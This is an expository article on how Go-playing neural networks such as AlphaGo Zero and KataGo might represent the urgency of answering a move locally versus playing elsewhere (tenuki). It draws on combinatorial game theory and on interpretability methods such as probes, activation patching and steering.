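# Tenuki and move urgency inside Go-playing neural networks

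## Tenuki, urgency and how a Go network chooses a move

In the board game Go, tenuki means playing elsewhere instead of answering the opponent's last move locally. It is the right choice when the best move elsewhere is worth more than any local reply. Strong players do it all the time. A common beginner's mistake is to answer every move locally.

The strongest Go players today are programs that combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and they too leave local exchanges when something bigger is available. The networks learned this through training, which adjusted their weights until they produced good moves, rather than from a hand-written rule. The weights come with no explanation of how they work. A network might compute something like the urgency of each region, meaning how much a player loses by not moving there now, compared with moving in the best place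 elsewhere. Or it might produce the same moves from many narrower pattern rules, none of which computes urgency. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from the moves alone, so the network's activations are worth examining.

### The rules

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid that is normally 19 lines by 19 (361 points). Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures the whole chain and removes it from the board.

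A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, but a player can place only one stone per turn. A group that cannot make two eyes is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Most of the very large threats in Go are threats to the life of a group.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Tromp and Taylor's rules in *The game of Go*, each player then scores one point for every stone of her colour on the board and one for every empty point that only her colour reaches. Those surrounded points are her territory. White, who moves second, usually gets a fixed bonus called komi.

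Ko complicates the study of tenuki. In a ko, a player captures a single stone in such a way that the opponent could capture straight back, and the two could repeat this forever. The rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, so the opponent has to play elsewhere first, usually with a threat big enough to need an answer, and can retake afterwards. The rules therefore force players away from what may be the most valuable spot on the board, and a researcher who took every distant move as a judgement that the local area could wait would get these cases backwards.

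### Replies that can wait and replies that cannot

A sente move requires an answer, so its player keeps the initiative, whereas a gote move gives the initiative away. *On the value of sente* (antti, 2020) gives a clear example of sente. White holds a corner, and Black plays a modest-looking stone at its edge that reduces White's territory by one point. White answers because, if White plays elsewhere, Black's next stone kills the whole corner group and the corner becomes black territory.

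Before Black played, a white move in the same region would have secured only one extra point, which is tiny for most of a game, so White could ignore it. After Black's move, a white move there saves the corner, which makes the region the biggest place on the board.

To illustrate an exchange with no forced reply, antti gives a deliberately artificial endgame. Four moves remain in separate places, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and none of them threatens anything further. The first player takes the 4. The second player has nothing to rescue there, so they play elsewhere and take the 3. The first player then takes the 2 and the second takes the 1, which leaves the first player two points ahead. Every move is gote, and every reply is an obvious tenuki.

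Real positions mostly fall between these. *When is a move sente?* (2025) points out that the opponent decides, because after Black plays a move, White can either reply or play elsewhere. A move is sente when the follow-up it creates is bigger than the move itself. One of the paper's examples is a white move at the edge with seven points at stake. White gets none if Black moves there first, three if White moves first and Black answers, and all seven if White moves twice. If Black ignores White's first move, either side could play there next, so White can expect the average of three and seven, which is five. Before anyone played, White could expect the average of zero and five, which is two and a half. White's first move gained two and a half points and the follow-up would gain only two, so the move is not sente, although the author's first instinct was that Black must reply.

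These local calculations don't settle whether to play elsewhere. A player whose corner is under threat should still abandon it if a larger group is dying on the other side of the board. A player can also gain the initiative and still be worse off. In a league game that antti discusses, White captured two stones, Black had to make a defensive capture in reply, and White was free to play anywhere. But no remaining move was as big as Black's defensive move, so White lost out on the exchange. Defining urgency as a comparison between the local position and the best place to play elsewhere covers both situations. Measuring it also requires choosing units and deciding where a region ends.

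The second of those choices is difficult. *Please precisely define* (daniel_the_smith, 2011), a Go forum thread, asked for a definition of tenuki that a program could apply to more than 65,000 professional games. Bill Spight replied that a move is tenuki if it is tactically unrelated to the last play, regardless of the distance between them. The standard hard case is the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board in which every move threatens capture. A distant stone in the ladder's path can rescue the fleeing chain, and Spight counts that stone as an answer. John Fairbairn objected that the Japanese word is narrower and covers only leaving a threat unanswered. Spight's broader sense suits work on networks better, because whether the last move was a threat is part of what researchers want to find out. But applying it requires tactical judgement, and daniel_the_smith was already using roughly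 a distance cut-off with a few tweaks. Any automatic method is therefore likely to mislabel some moves.

### From a position to a move

The design that most Go research now assumes goes back to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program of 2017 which learned from nothing except the rules and games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, generalised it to other games under the name AlphaZero. In both, one network takes a position $s$ and returns two things,

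$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of move probabilities, $v$ is an estimate of the result, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights.

Just after Black's threat against the corner, with White to move, the AlphaGo Zero network described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) receives the position as 17 board-sized grids of zeros and ones. Eight grids mark White's stones now and at the seven previous time steps, eight do the same for Black's, and the last gives the colour to play. The network needs this history because ko depends on earlier positions. The history is also useful for tenuki because Black's newest stone is on the current grid but missing from the one before, which gives the network enough information to work out where the opponent just played. KataGo, an open-source program that Wu (2020) introduced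 in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, makes this easier by marking the last five moves explicitly. Its input also includes some Go-specific facts, such as which stones have only one, two or three liberties.

The stack then goes through the trunk, the shared layers that feed all the outputs. Each layer has a set of filters, and each filter computes a new number for every intersection from the 3 by 3 patch around it. A filter's output over the whole board is a channel, and each number in it for a given board position is an activation. AlphaGo Zero has 256 channels per layer, so each layer holds 361 × 256 = 92,416 activations. The layers are paired into 19 or 39 residual blocks. Each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so information from early layers can reach much later ones.

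Sliding filters suit Go, as the AlphaZero paper points out, because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and liberties depend on adjacent points. They are less suited to judging urgency, which requires comparing one corner with another that may be fifteen lines away. A 3 by 3 filter covers that distance only over many layers. As a shortcut, KataGo adds global pooling, which feeds whole-board summaries back to every intersection.

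At the top of the trunk the policy head turns the activations into 362 scores, one for each intersection and one for passing. These unnormalised scores are logits, and a softmax converts them to probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},$$

with $z_a$ the logit of move $a$. No output stands for "answer" or "play elsewhere". An observer who wants the network's probability of tenuki has to draw a boundary around the corner and add up the probabilities of the moves outside it, which brings the forum's problem straight back. The value head, meanwhile, squeezes the same activations down to one number between −1 and 1, the expected result for the player to move.

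The program does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, 1,600 simulated lines of play per move during AlphaGo Zero's training. Each simulation starts from the current position and steps down the tree of continuations, choosing at every position the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N$ is the number of visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. A move with a high policy probability gets early visits, but it keeps getting them only if its evaluations stay good. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path. Suppose the policy at first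 favours a large move on the far side of the board. In some simulations Black will then kill the corner, the value head will rate those positions as bad for White, $Q$ for the distant move will fall, and more visits will go to the move that saves the corner. At the end the program picks a move according to the visit counts.

Those counts are also what the network learns from. After each self-play game, training adjusts the weights to reduce

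$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the value $v$ towards the actual result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second pulls the policy $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the distribution of the search's visits over moves, and the third keeps the weights small. KataGo adds further targets, such as who ends up owning each point, but its core is the same. The policy thus learns to predict in one pass the distribution that a search would produce after many passes, although the loss has no term for sente, regions or urgency.

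Much of AlphaGo Zero's skill is in the network itself. Silver and colleagues tested the larger network without search, playing whichever move had the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that beat the European champion. The raw policy must therefore often choose correctly between answering locally and playing elsewhere in a single pass. With search, the same network reached 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap means winning three games in four. A good move by the full program therefore proves little about the network, because the search may have found the refutation by playing it out. The same paper lists sente among the Go concepts that AlphaGo Zero came to understand, but this describes how the program played and doesn't establish what the activations contain.

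### Reading activations and changing them

The usual way to look for a concept inside a network is a linear probe. A researcher collects positions with known labels, say the urgency of the corner in points, runs the network on each, and records the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at some layer. The network's weights stay frozen. The researcher then fits

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b,$$

choosing the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{y}$ comes as close as possible to the label. For a yes-or-no concept the right-hand side goes through a function that squashes it into a probability. What counts is accuracy on positions that the fitting never touched, particularly if $\mathbf{h}$ is a full layer of 92,416 numbers, since a probe with that many weights can memorise a small set of examples. If the probe succeeds, the concept is linearly represented at that layer: a weighted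 sum of activations recovers it, or in geometric terms it varies along one direction in the space of activations, the direction $\mathbf{w}$.

Urgency may be a concept that a probe can decode from the network's activations, but not linearly. Suppose the network stores the value of the best move in each region, $m_1, m_2, m_3$ and so on, each along its own direction. The urgency of region 1 is then roughly $m_1$ minus the largest of the others. A maximum is not a weighted sum, so a linear probe could only approximate urgency, while a probe with one extra nonlinear layer might compute it easily. The nonlinear probe's success would leave open whether the network ever compares the regions or only the probe does. The network could store no urgency anywhere, with the comparison happening only in the softmax, where every move's probability depends on all the other logits.

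A probe can also recover information that the network doesn't use. The number of stones on the board, for example, is the sum of the two input grids that mark the current stones, so a linear probe on the input recovers it perfectly even if the network is untrained. Stone count also tracks the value of moves. By antti's estimate, the first moves of a game are worth about 13 points each, and the last ones a third of a point. A probe for urgency could therefore score fairly well by detecting little more than how far the game has gone, which the network might not use when deciding whether to save the corner. High accuracy would then be almost no evidence of how the network chooses moves.

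To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it. Activation patching uses two positions, such as the corner under threat and the same board with Black's last stone somewhere harmless. The researcher runs the network on the harmless position but replaces some of its activations, perhaps those around the corner at one layer, with those from the threatened position. If the logit of the saving move rises sharply relative to moves elsewhere, the patched activations carry information that makes the network favor that move. They may also carry simpler information, such as where Black's last stone is, so a successful patch locates the relevant information but doesn't identify it.

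Steering is more specific. It adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w},$$

and leaves the board alone. If $\mathbf{w}$ really is the corner's urgency, a positive $\alpha$ should shift probability towards a reply in the corner, and a negative one should shift it towards the best moves elsewhere. Ablation removes something instead, by setting activations to zero or to their average over many positions, or by deleting the part that lies along one direction. The word has a second meaning in this literature. Wu's "ablation runs" trained fresh versions of KataGo for about two days with one component missing, and the version without Go-specific input features and two small endgame optimisations reached an Elo of 1,168 against 1,329 for the complete program. That measures what helps a network learn. Ablating activations in a finished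 network measures what it relies on.

Interventions can also mislead. A large enough push along almost any direction will disturb the policy, and deleting activations that all the network's judgements depend on will make it miss the saving move along with every other good move. An intervention therefore shows that the network uses urgency to choose moves only if the output changes in the expected way: raising urgency should produce more local replies, lowering it should produce fewer, and either edit should have little effect on unrelated judgements.

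There are three separate questions about urgency in a Go network. The first is whether any kind of probe can read it from the activations, on positions where stone count and similar shortcuts don't help. The second is whether it is linear, so that a single direction carries it. The third is whether the network uses it, so that changing it changes whether the network answers the opponent's last move or plays elsewhere. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. Stone count, for example, is readable and perfectly linear before training begins, and a network could rely on a form of urgency that no linear probe would find.

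## How urgency can be measured in a position

To train a probe for urgency, a researcher first has to choose a way to measure it. One option is the temperature of a region, which measures how much the next move there is worth. The researcher could also subtract the value of the best move outside the region from the value of the best move inside it, calculate how much a player would lose by passing, or record whether the next move is far from the last one. These measures disagree even in very simple positions, so a successful probe for one of them may be no evidence about the others.

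### Temperature

Combinatorial game theory deals with positions that break up into regions which don't affect each other. Berlekamp and Wolfe (1994), in *Mathematical Go Chilling Gets the Last Point*, applied it to Go and solved real endgame problems that had stumped professionals. The simplest kind of region is a switch, where one move by either player settles everything. Suppose Black ends up with $x$ points there if she moves first and $y$ if White does. The region's mean $\mu$ and temperature $t$, as defined by Müller, Berlekamp and Spight, in *Generalized Thermography*, are then

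$$\mu = \frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad t = \frac{x-y}{2}.$$

A region's mean is its average value, and its temperature is how much a move there gains over the mean. If a region is worth +4 points when Black moves first and −4 when White does, its mean is 0 and its temperature is 4. Go players traditionally count the whole swing, so they would call this an 8-point move. Bill Spight's *Go Thermography* (2002) uses temperatures throughout and explains in a footnote that its 3½-point plays are 7-point plays in the usual count. Mixing the two conventions in a set of labels would make some of them wrong by a factor of two.

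Most regions hold more than one move. Berlekamp (1996), in *The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games*, handles these by making players pay a tax $t$ to the opponent for every move. Write $L_t(G)$ for Black's score in region $G$ when she starts and $R_t(G)$ for her score when White starts. Until the two scores meet,

$$L_t(G) = \max_{G^L} R_t(G^L) - t, \qquad R_t(G) = \min_{G^R} L_t(G^R) + t,$$

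where $G^L$ runs over the positions Black can move to and $G^R$ over those White can move to. With no tax, both players usually want to go first. As the tax rises, going first becomes less attractive, until at some tax $L_t$ and $R_t$ are equal. That tax is the temperature of the region and the common score is its mean. At higher taxes both players would rather leave the region alone. Informally, Berlekamp describes temperature as the average gain from a move in a very large game.

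If neither player's move creates a bigger follow-up, this reduces to

$$t(G) = \tfrac12\left(\mu(G^L) - \mu(G^R)\right).$$

The seven-point edge position from *When is a move sente?* fits this formula. White's move lowered the region's temperature from 2½ to 2, whereas a sente move raises it.

Whether to reply in a hotter region depends on the rest of the board, which Müller and colleagues summarise in one number, the ambient temperature. Under Berlekamp's rule, Sentestrat, a player replies locally if the opponent's last move made its region hotter than the ambient temperature, and otherwise plays in the hottest region on the board.

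A 1998 game illustrates the rule. Jiang Zhujiu and Rui Naiwei, two professionals of the highest rank, played with a stack of coupons beside the board, worth from 20 points down to half a point. A player could take the top coupon instead of placing a stone, so its value set the ambient temperature. Where Spight's analysis begins, the top coupon was worth 4 points. White had a move in the north with a temperature of 3.42, which was less than the coupon's value. But the move would raise the local temperature to about 4.3, above the coupon's value, so Black should answer, and White would keep the initiative.

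The same game also shows why accurate temperature labels are hard to obtain. Rui took the 4-point coupon while a region in the southwest was hotter, and she lost by half a point from a position that Spight's analysis has her winning by two and a half. Both players then ignored the hottest region on the board for several turns. According to *Temperatures of games and coupons* (Berlekamp, 2017), they had estimated the southwest's temperature at slightly under 4 during play, while months of analysis put it at about 5. The value of 3.42 for the north required a database of more than 20,000 positions. A researcher who wants temperature labels for thousands of middlegame positions will therefore have to use estimates, and professional moves are a noisy guide to which region was hottest.

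### Three regions, four measures

The other measures need some notation. Let $V(m)$ be the score margin that the player to move ends up with if she plays $m$ and both sides play well afterwards, and let $R$ be the region where the opponent has just played. The comparison between inside and outside is

$$U(R) = \max_{m \in R} V(m) - \max_{m \notin R} V(m).$$

This is urgency proper. When it is negative, the player should play elsewhere, and $-U(R)$ is the tenuki margin, the number of points she gains by doing so. The cost of passing is

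$$K = \max_m V(m) - V(\text{pass}),$$

and the distance measure is

$$D = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(m, m_{\text{last}}) \ge k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ counts steps along the lines of the board between the new move and the previous one, and $k$ is a threshold that the researcher picks.

Suppose three independent regions, A, B and C, remain. Whoever moves first in a region gains 6 points in A, 4 in B or 1 in C, and the other player loses the same amount. The opponent has just played in B, and these are the values after that move. Any points the opponent gained with it lower the score of every option equally, so they don't affect the comparison.

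If the player leaves B and takes A, the opponent takes B and she takes C, for a net score of 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. If she answers in B, the opponent takes A and she takes C, for 4 − 6 + 1 = −1. If she passes, the opponent takes A, she takes B and the opponent takes C, for −6 + 4 − 1 = −3. Playing elsewhere is therefore 4 points better than answering and 6 points better than passing.

Suppose the opponent's move had raised B to plus or minus 9. Answering nets 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 and tenuki nets 6 − 9 + 1 = −2, so the player should answer.

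The general formula follows from writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three temperatures. When A and B are the two hottest regions, tenuki nets $a - b + c$ and answering nets $b - a + c$. The difference is

$$(a-b+c)-(b-a+c) = 2(a-b),$$

twice the difference in temperature between A and B. The factor of two appears because the players swap regions: choosing B over A costs a player the difference between them, and the opponent gains the same amount.

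This result doesn't apply when another region is hotter than B but cooler than A. The opponent's next move then won't be in B, and the margin depends on that other region instead. The table gives the original position, the one with the hotter B, and two other cases.

| Temperatures of A, B, C | Temperature of B | Urgency of B, $U$ | Cost of passing, $K$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6, 4, 1 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
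| 6, 9, 1 | 9 | +6 | 8 |
| 6, 1, 4 | 1 | −4 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

In the third row, B's temperature has dropped from 4 to 1, but its urgency is the same as in the first. In the last row, two regions are hot, yet passing loses only 2 points because if the opponent takes one, the player takes the other, a pairing Go players call miai. The loss from passing barely changes between the first two rows even though the right decision reverses, so it is a poor substitute for urgency. It describes the whole board and doesn't show where to play. The table omits distance because these numbers don't determine whether B is three lines from A or fifteen.

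The size of the margin also changes on a fuller board. When there are many regions with closely spaced temperatures, Berlekamp forecasts that the player to move will finish ahead of the total of the means by half the ambient temperature. If she plays in a region of temperature $b$ when the ambient temperature is $a$, she gains $b$ and gives her opponent a move worth $a/2$, so she finishes ahead by $b - a/2$ instead of $a/2$. She loses $a - b$, half of what the three-region formula would give. By the same reasoning, passing loses $a$. The forecast fits the start of the game, since Berlekamp takes the empty board to have a temperature of about 13, which agrees with antti's estimate for the first moves, and the usual komi of 6½ points is half of that.

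### Where the sum of regions fails

Follow-up threats can make the hottest region the wrong place to play. In an example of Berlekamp's, Black must choose between two regions. In the first, she gets 10 points by moving, but if White moves there he threatens to gain a further 20, Black answers, and the region ends at 0. In the second, she gets 0 by moving and loses 18 if White moves. Their temperatures are 10 and 9. If Black takes the hotter region, White takes the other and she finishes at −8. If she takes the cooler one, White plays his threat, she answers it, and she finishes at 0. Under the formula for switches, the hotter region would be better by 2 points, but the cooler one is better by 8. White had just moved in the cooler region, so Sentestrat makes the correct choice by replying there. *Bounding Game Temperature Using Confusion Intervals* (2019) says the hottest region is rarely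 not the best one, but a network that learned only to rank temperatures would lose points in those cases.

Ko makes urgency harder to measure. In Spight's simplest example, Black can win a ko with one move and end up with 3 points, while White needs two moves to win it and hold her to −4. The 7-point difference is spread over three moves, so the temperature is 2⅓. Even when the temperatures of two regions are known, playing in the hotter one can be a mistake. In another of his positions, an ordinary gote play has a temperature of 15½, a ko has a temperature of 12, and neither player has a ko threat. If Black takes the gote play for 23 points, White wins the ko for 8, leaving Black with 15. If Black captures in the ko first, White makes the gote play for 8, and Black then finishes the ko for 28, leaving her with 20. When nothing else of value remains, starting with the ko is therefore 5 points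 better, even though its temperature is lower. Once moves elsewhere are worth more than 5 points, winning the ko no longer justifies the extra move Black needs.

For some kos, no single temperature determines when to play. The thousand-year ko is a corner position that either player can turn into a ko or into a stalemate where neither wants to move. Berlekamp analyses one in which White has enough ko threats to win any ko. When the ambient temperature is between 11 and 7, Black is eager to start the ko. Between 7 and 3, both players prefer to play elsewhere, and below 3, both want to play there. For other kos, the mean value depends on who has more threats, and those threats may be anywhere on the board, so the region's value can't be computed from the region alone.

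Even without ko, regions in real games affect each other. If a group dies in the middlegame, its neighbour may lose its only route to safety. Müller and colleagues require walls of safe stones between regions, which are present in a finished endgame but mostly missing in the middlegame, so the approach works best late in the game. In *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames*, Müller and Gasser (1996) describe their program, which plays a class of endgames perfectly but can only calculate bounds where the best play depends on ko.

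Most of these problems don't affect urgency in the sense of $U(R)$. It needs a boundary around the region, but the region doesn't have to be independent, because $V$ already takes the whole board into account. A strong engine can estimate it by searching once for the best move inside the boundary and once for the best move outside. The result depends on the units. Engines usually report a win rate, which flattens when one side is far ahead. In the three-region example, the 4 points between answering and tenuki would decide an even game, but a player 40 points ahead wins either way, so urgency in win rate would be close to zero even though urgency in points hasn't changed. Neither unit is always the right one. For a network trained only to win, 4 points matter little when it is 40 ahead, so a points label may fail to predict its moves there even if it computes urgency well in close games.

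### Atari that needs an answer and atari that doesn't

An atari is a move that leaves an enemy group with one liberty, so that the next move can capture it. It doesn't always need a reply, because the group may be too small to be worth saving. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (October 2026), Chen, Deng and Paullada published a set of positions that separates the threat of capture from its value. They took the positions from professional games and used KataGo to estimate what each candidate move was worth, with 1,000 search visits per query.

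The set has 1,000 pairs of boards that differ in the location of a single stone. On one board of each pair, a local move puts a group in atari, and KataGo rates it within 2 points of an important move elsewhere. On the other, the shifted stone gives the group an extra liberty, so the same local move is no longer atari and trails the other move by at least 4 points. A further 500 positions contain a real atari that the opponent should ignore. These are KataGo's average win rates for the player about to choose a move:

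| Position | Local move | Important move | Poor control move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atari with a sente effect | 48.0% | 52.9% | 1.8% |
| One stone shifted, no atari | 4.6% | 48.6% | 1.1% |
| Atari without a sente effect | 3.8% | 47.9% | – |

In the first case, the player can start with the atari, get a reply, and still reach the important point in time. In the other two, the opponent ignores the local move and plays elsewhere, and the player's win rate drops sharply. To account for the flattening of win rates, Chen and colleagues first checked the differences in points, then kept positions where the good moves had win rates between 30% and 70%. In that range, a few points change the win rate a lot, so the drop from 48% to 4% doesn't measure how many points are at stake.

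These positions can be used to compare a local move with a move elsewhere, but mostly from the side of the player making the threat. The 500 ignorable ataris come closest to measuring urgency for the player who has to reply. In each, the opponent's best move elsewhere had to beat the move that saves the group by at least 4 points, which is a tenuki margin of 4 or more. The selection rules for the paired boards contain no such check. They establish that the atari is about as good as the important move, which would also be true of an atari that was just a big gote play. Before using those boards as examples of a required answer, a researcher would want to confirm that saving the group is the opponent's best reply. None of the positions comes with a temperature or a measure of the points lost by passing.

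The test also shows that a system could easily mistake the shape of a threat for its urgency. Chen and colleagues ran it on LoGos, a language model for Go that they had fine-tuned to name moves and estimate win rates. LoGos correctly answered atari for the first board and no atari for the second in only 14.6% of pairs, and it called the move atari on both boards in 58.1%. When it called the local move atari on a board with the shifted stone, its win rates clearly favoured one move in only about a tenth of cases. In those cases it preferred the local move 90.8% of the time, although that move was much worse. This association doesn't prove that the atari label caused the preference. Still, a probe for urgency trained mostly on positions where atari and urgency coincide could end up detecting atari instead.

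### Tension and distance

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, also published in October 2026, take a different approach and measure how strongly the parts of a board depend on each other. They start from KataGo's estimates of who will end up owning each point. The chains of stones and the contested empty zones become the nodes of a network. The program then places an extra stone for the player to move on a random empty point, looks at how the estimates shift, and repeats this several times. Two nodes get a strong link if their ownership tends to shift together, whether towards the same player or towards opposite ones:

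$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\,\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\,\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the shift in average ownership around node $i$, the bar denotes the average over the random stones, and $d_{ij}$ is the shortest distance between nodes $i$ and $j$. $E$ depends on the liberties of a chain or the size of a zone. The length $L_0$ is $\sqrt{m/\pi}$, where $m$ is the number of legal moves. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of the matrix of these weights. It grows when many nodes have strong links at the same time.

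Tension is separate from the four measures and has no term for what a move gains. In 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, changes in tension accounted for only about 2% of the variance in win-rate changes. In the study of tenuki, tension is useful as a check on the region sum. When it is low, a researcher can judge regions separately, and their temperatures are meaningful. High tension is harder to interpret, because either a fierce fight confined to one corner or a dependence that spans the board can produce it. The formula also discounts distant links heavily. With 200 legal moves left, $L_0$ is about 8, so a link across fifteen lines keeps roughly 15% of its strength. A stone in the far corner that rescues a ladder would therefore add little to the tension.

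Cerioli and colleagues use the distance measure to identify tenuki, counting any move at least 8 steps from the previous one. In 200 KataGo self-play games, most of the sharp drops in tension came right after such moves. This is suggestive, since one might expect a player to leave an area once it has settled. But they check for distant moves before captures, so a distant capture counts as tenuki. The counts also don't show how common distant moves are when tension stays level.

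Anyone can compute distance from a game record without an engine. It also tracks skill to some extent: in the human games that Cerioli and colleagues studied, beginners played close to the previous move and stronger players played further away. But moves chosen at random are also far apart, so distance alone doesn't show that a player is judging urgency. A threshold of 8 would also wrongly count distant ladder-rescuing stones and ko threats as tenuki, and it would miss a move to a separate region just across a wall of safe stones.

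## Why training to predict good moves rewards tracking urgency

The loss that trains AlphaGo Zero never mentions urgency, but it does penalise a network for misjudging it. Take the corner under threat, call the points around it $R$, and count every move outside $R$ as tenuki, including a pass. Let $\pi_R$ be the share of the search's visits that go to moves inside $R$, and $p_R$ the probability the network gives those moves. The policy part of the loss then splits exactly into three pieces:

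$$
\begin{aligned}
-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a ={}& -\pi_R\log p_R-(1-\pi_R)\log(1-p_R)\\
& -\sum_{a\in R}\pi_a\log\frac{p_a}{p_R}\;-\sum_{a\notin R}\pi_a\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_R}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the loss for predicting whether the player answers in the corner. The bottom line is the loss for choosing among the possible answers and among the moves elsewhere. If the search puts 10% of its visits in the corner and the network gives the corner 50%, the top line is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a correct estimate. The loss can be split this way for any region of the board, so training penalizes the network for misjudging how likely the next move is to fall in that region.

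Adding a small constant to every logit in the corner changes the loss at a rate of $p_R-\pi_R$, the network's probability for the corner minus the target probability. Training therefore lowers the corner's logits as a group when the network gives the corner too much probability, and raises them when it gives too little. Adding the same constant to every logit on the board leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between logits matter, so the network has to score local replies, including the saving move, on the same scale as distant moves.

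The probability of tenuki and the probability of answering have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{tenuki})}{P(\text{answer})}=\log\sum_{a\notin R}e^{z_a}-\log\sum_{a\in R}e^{z_a}.$$

Each term on the right is a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. It exceeds the largest logit in its group by between zero and the logarithm of the number of moves in the group. The tenuki log-odds therefore have the same form as the tenuki margin $-U(R)$, the best move outside minus the best move inside, with logits in place of points. The smoothing can matter. If two corner moves have logits of 3 and 1 and three distant moves each have a logit of 2, the most probable move is in the corner, but the total probability of tenuki is still 49%.

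The log-odds don't measure urgency in points, because the policy learns from visits. Suppose the search is choosing between one local and one distant move, and the weaker one, $a$, has an average evaluation $\Delta$ below the other's. The search keeps visiting $a$ only while its exploration bonus makes up for the gap, so after $N$ visits in total

$$N(a)\approx\frac{c\,P(a)\sqrt{N}}{\Delta}.$$

With 1,000 visits, KataGo's $c$ of 1.1 and a policy that starts out evenly split between two moves, the weaker move gets about 87 visits if the gap in value is 0.2 and about 43 if it is 0.4. Doubling the gap raises the log-odds of the stronger move only from about 2.4 to 3.1. When there is no gap, as Wu notes, visits roughly follow the policy's existing probabilities. In a miai position, where two regions are equally big, the training target therefore mostly repeats the network's existing policy.

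The output of any network with a good policy therefore contains something like urgency, which an observer can calculate for any region of the board. It is still unclear whether the network computes a separate urgency variable earlier in its computation.

### Scoring patterns one at a time

A network could get the tenuki log-odds right without a variable for urgency. It could instead learn thousands of narrow rules, each scoring one kind of local shape. One rule might give a logit of 6 to a point that saves a large group, another 3 to an extension along an empty side, and another −2 to a one-point endgame move. Each rule would use only the stones around its point, and the softmax would compare the scores. If more valuable moves get higher scores, the network will usually play in the hottest region, which is usually correct when regions are independent.

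The policy loss can't rule this out, since it depends only on the final probabilities. It also averages over many positions where the right move follows from a familiar shape. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2016) warned that a network might predict most ordinary moves from local patterns and still lose by missing one or two critical ones. Their strongest network without search, part of the Darkforest bot, won 72.6% of games against the Pachi program running a heavy search, while an earlier network had won 11.0%. Yet their design predicted human moves only about two percentage points more accurately than the earlier one. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a network handles the few moves that decide a game, and a badly timed tenuki is often one of those.

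### KataGo's other targets

KataGo's network also has to predict several things besides the next move. These are the main terms in its 2020 loss, where $b$ is the width of the board:

| Target | Weight | What the network predicts |
|---|---:|---|
| Policy | 1 | The search's visits on this turn |
| Result | 1.5 | Win or loss |
| Ownership | $1.5/b^2$ per point | Who owns each intersection at the end |
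| Final score | 0.02 and 0.02 | The probability of each score difference |
| Opponent's reply | 0.15 | The search's visits on the next turn |

Wu reports mostly guessing the weights on the additional targets, aiming to make their gradients roughly 10% to 40% as large as those of the main policy and value terms.

Predicting the winner of a close game requires some idea of how the regions' temperatures rank. In the earlier three-region example, the player to move finishes 3 points ahead, or 4 if region B's temperature rises from 4 to 9. On a board with many regions, however, the player to move gains about half the ambient temperature. The network could estimate that from how far the game has progressed, without knowing which region is hottest. The game's result is also a weak training signal because each game supplies only one noisy win or loss.

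**Final score.** This target is in points, the same unit as urgency. One of its two terms rewards the network for predicting the exact score and the other for being close. The predicted score also affects the search, which adds a bonus to the value of winning:

$$u_{\text{score}}(x)=0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{19}\right),$$

where $x$ is the final margin on a full-sized board and $x_0$ is the margin the network expects when the search begins. (Wu started the coefficient at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.) Near $x_0$, four points are worth about 0.05, while turning a loss into a win is worth 2. This gives KataGo a small reason to prefer the bigger move even when it is 40 points ahead.

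**Ownership.** Purely local rules have the most trouble with ownership. In the three-region example, the player to move takes A, at temperature 6, and the opponent takes B, at temperature 4. If B's temperature rises to 9, the player to move takes B instead and the opponent takes A. The points in A then go to the opponent, even though no stone in or near A has changed.

For moves, the softmax could make this comparison at the very end, but the ownership prediction has no such step. KataGo computes each point's owner from the trunk's activations at that point alone, through two layers and a function that maps the result to between −1 and 1. To predict A's owner correctly in both cases, the trunk must already have carried information about B across the board to A.

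This is the best argument from training that the network makes a comparison internally, but it has gaps. The network could hedge by predicting a value near zero for contested points, which would add little to its loss if most points on the board have an obvious owner. The information that reaches A could also be a forecast that the opponent will get there first, without any measure of how much is at stake. The policy head also might not use that information.

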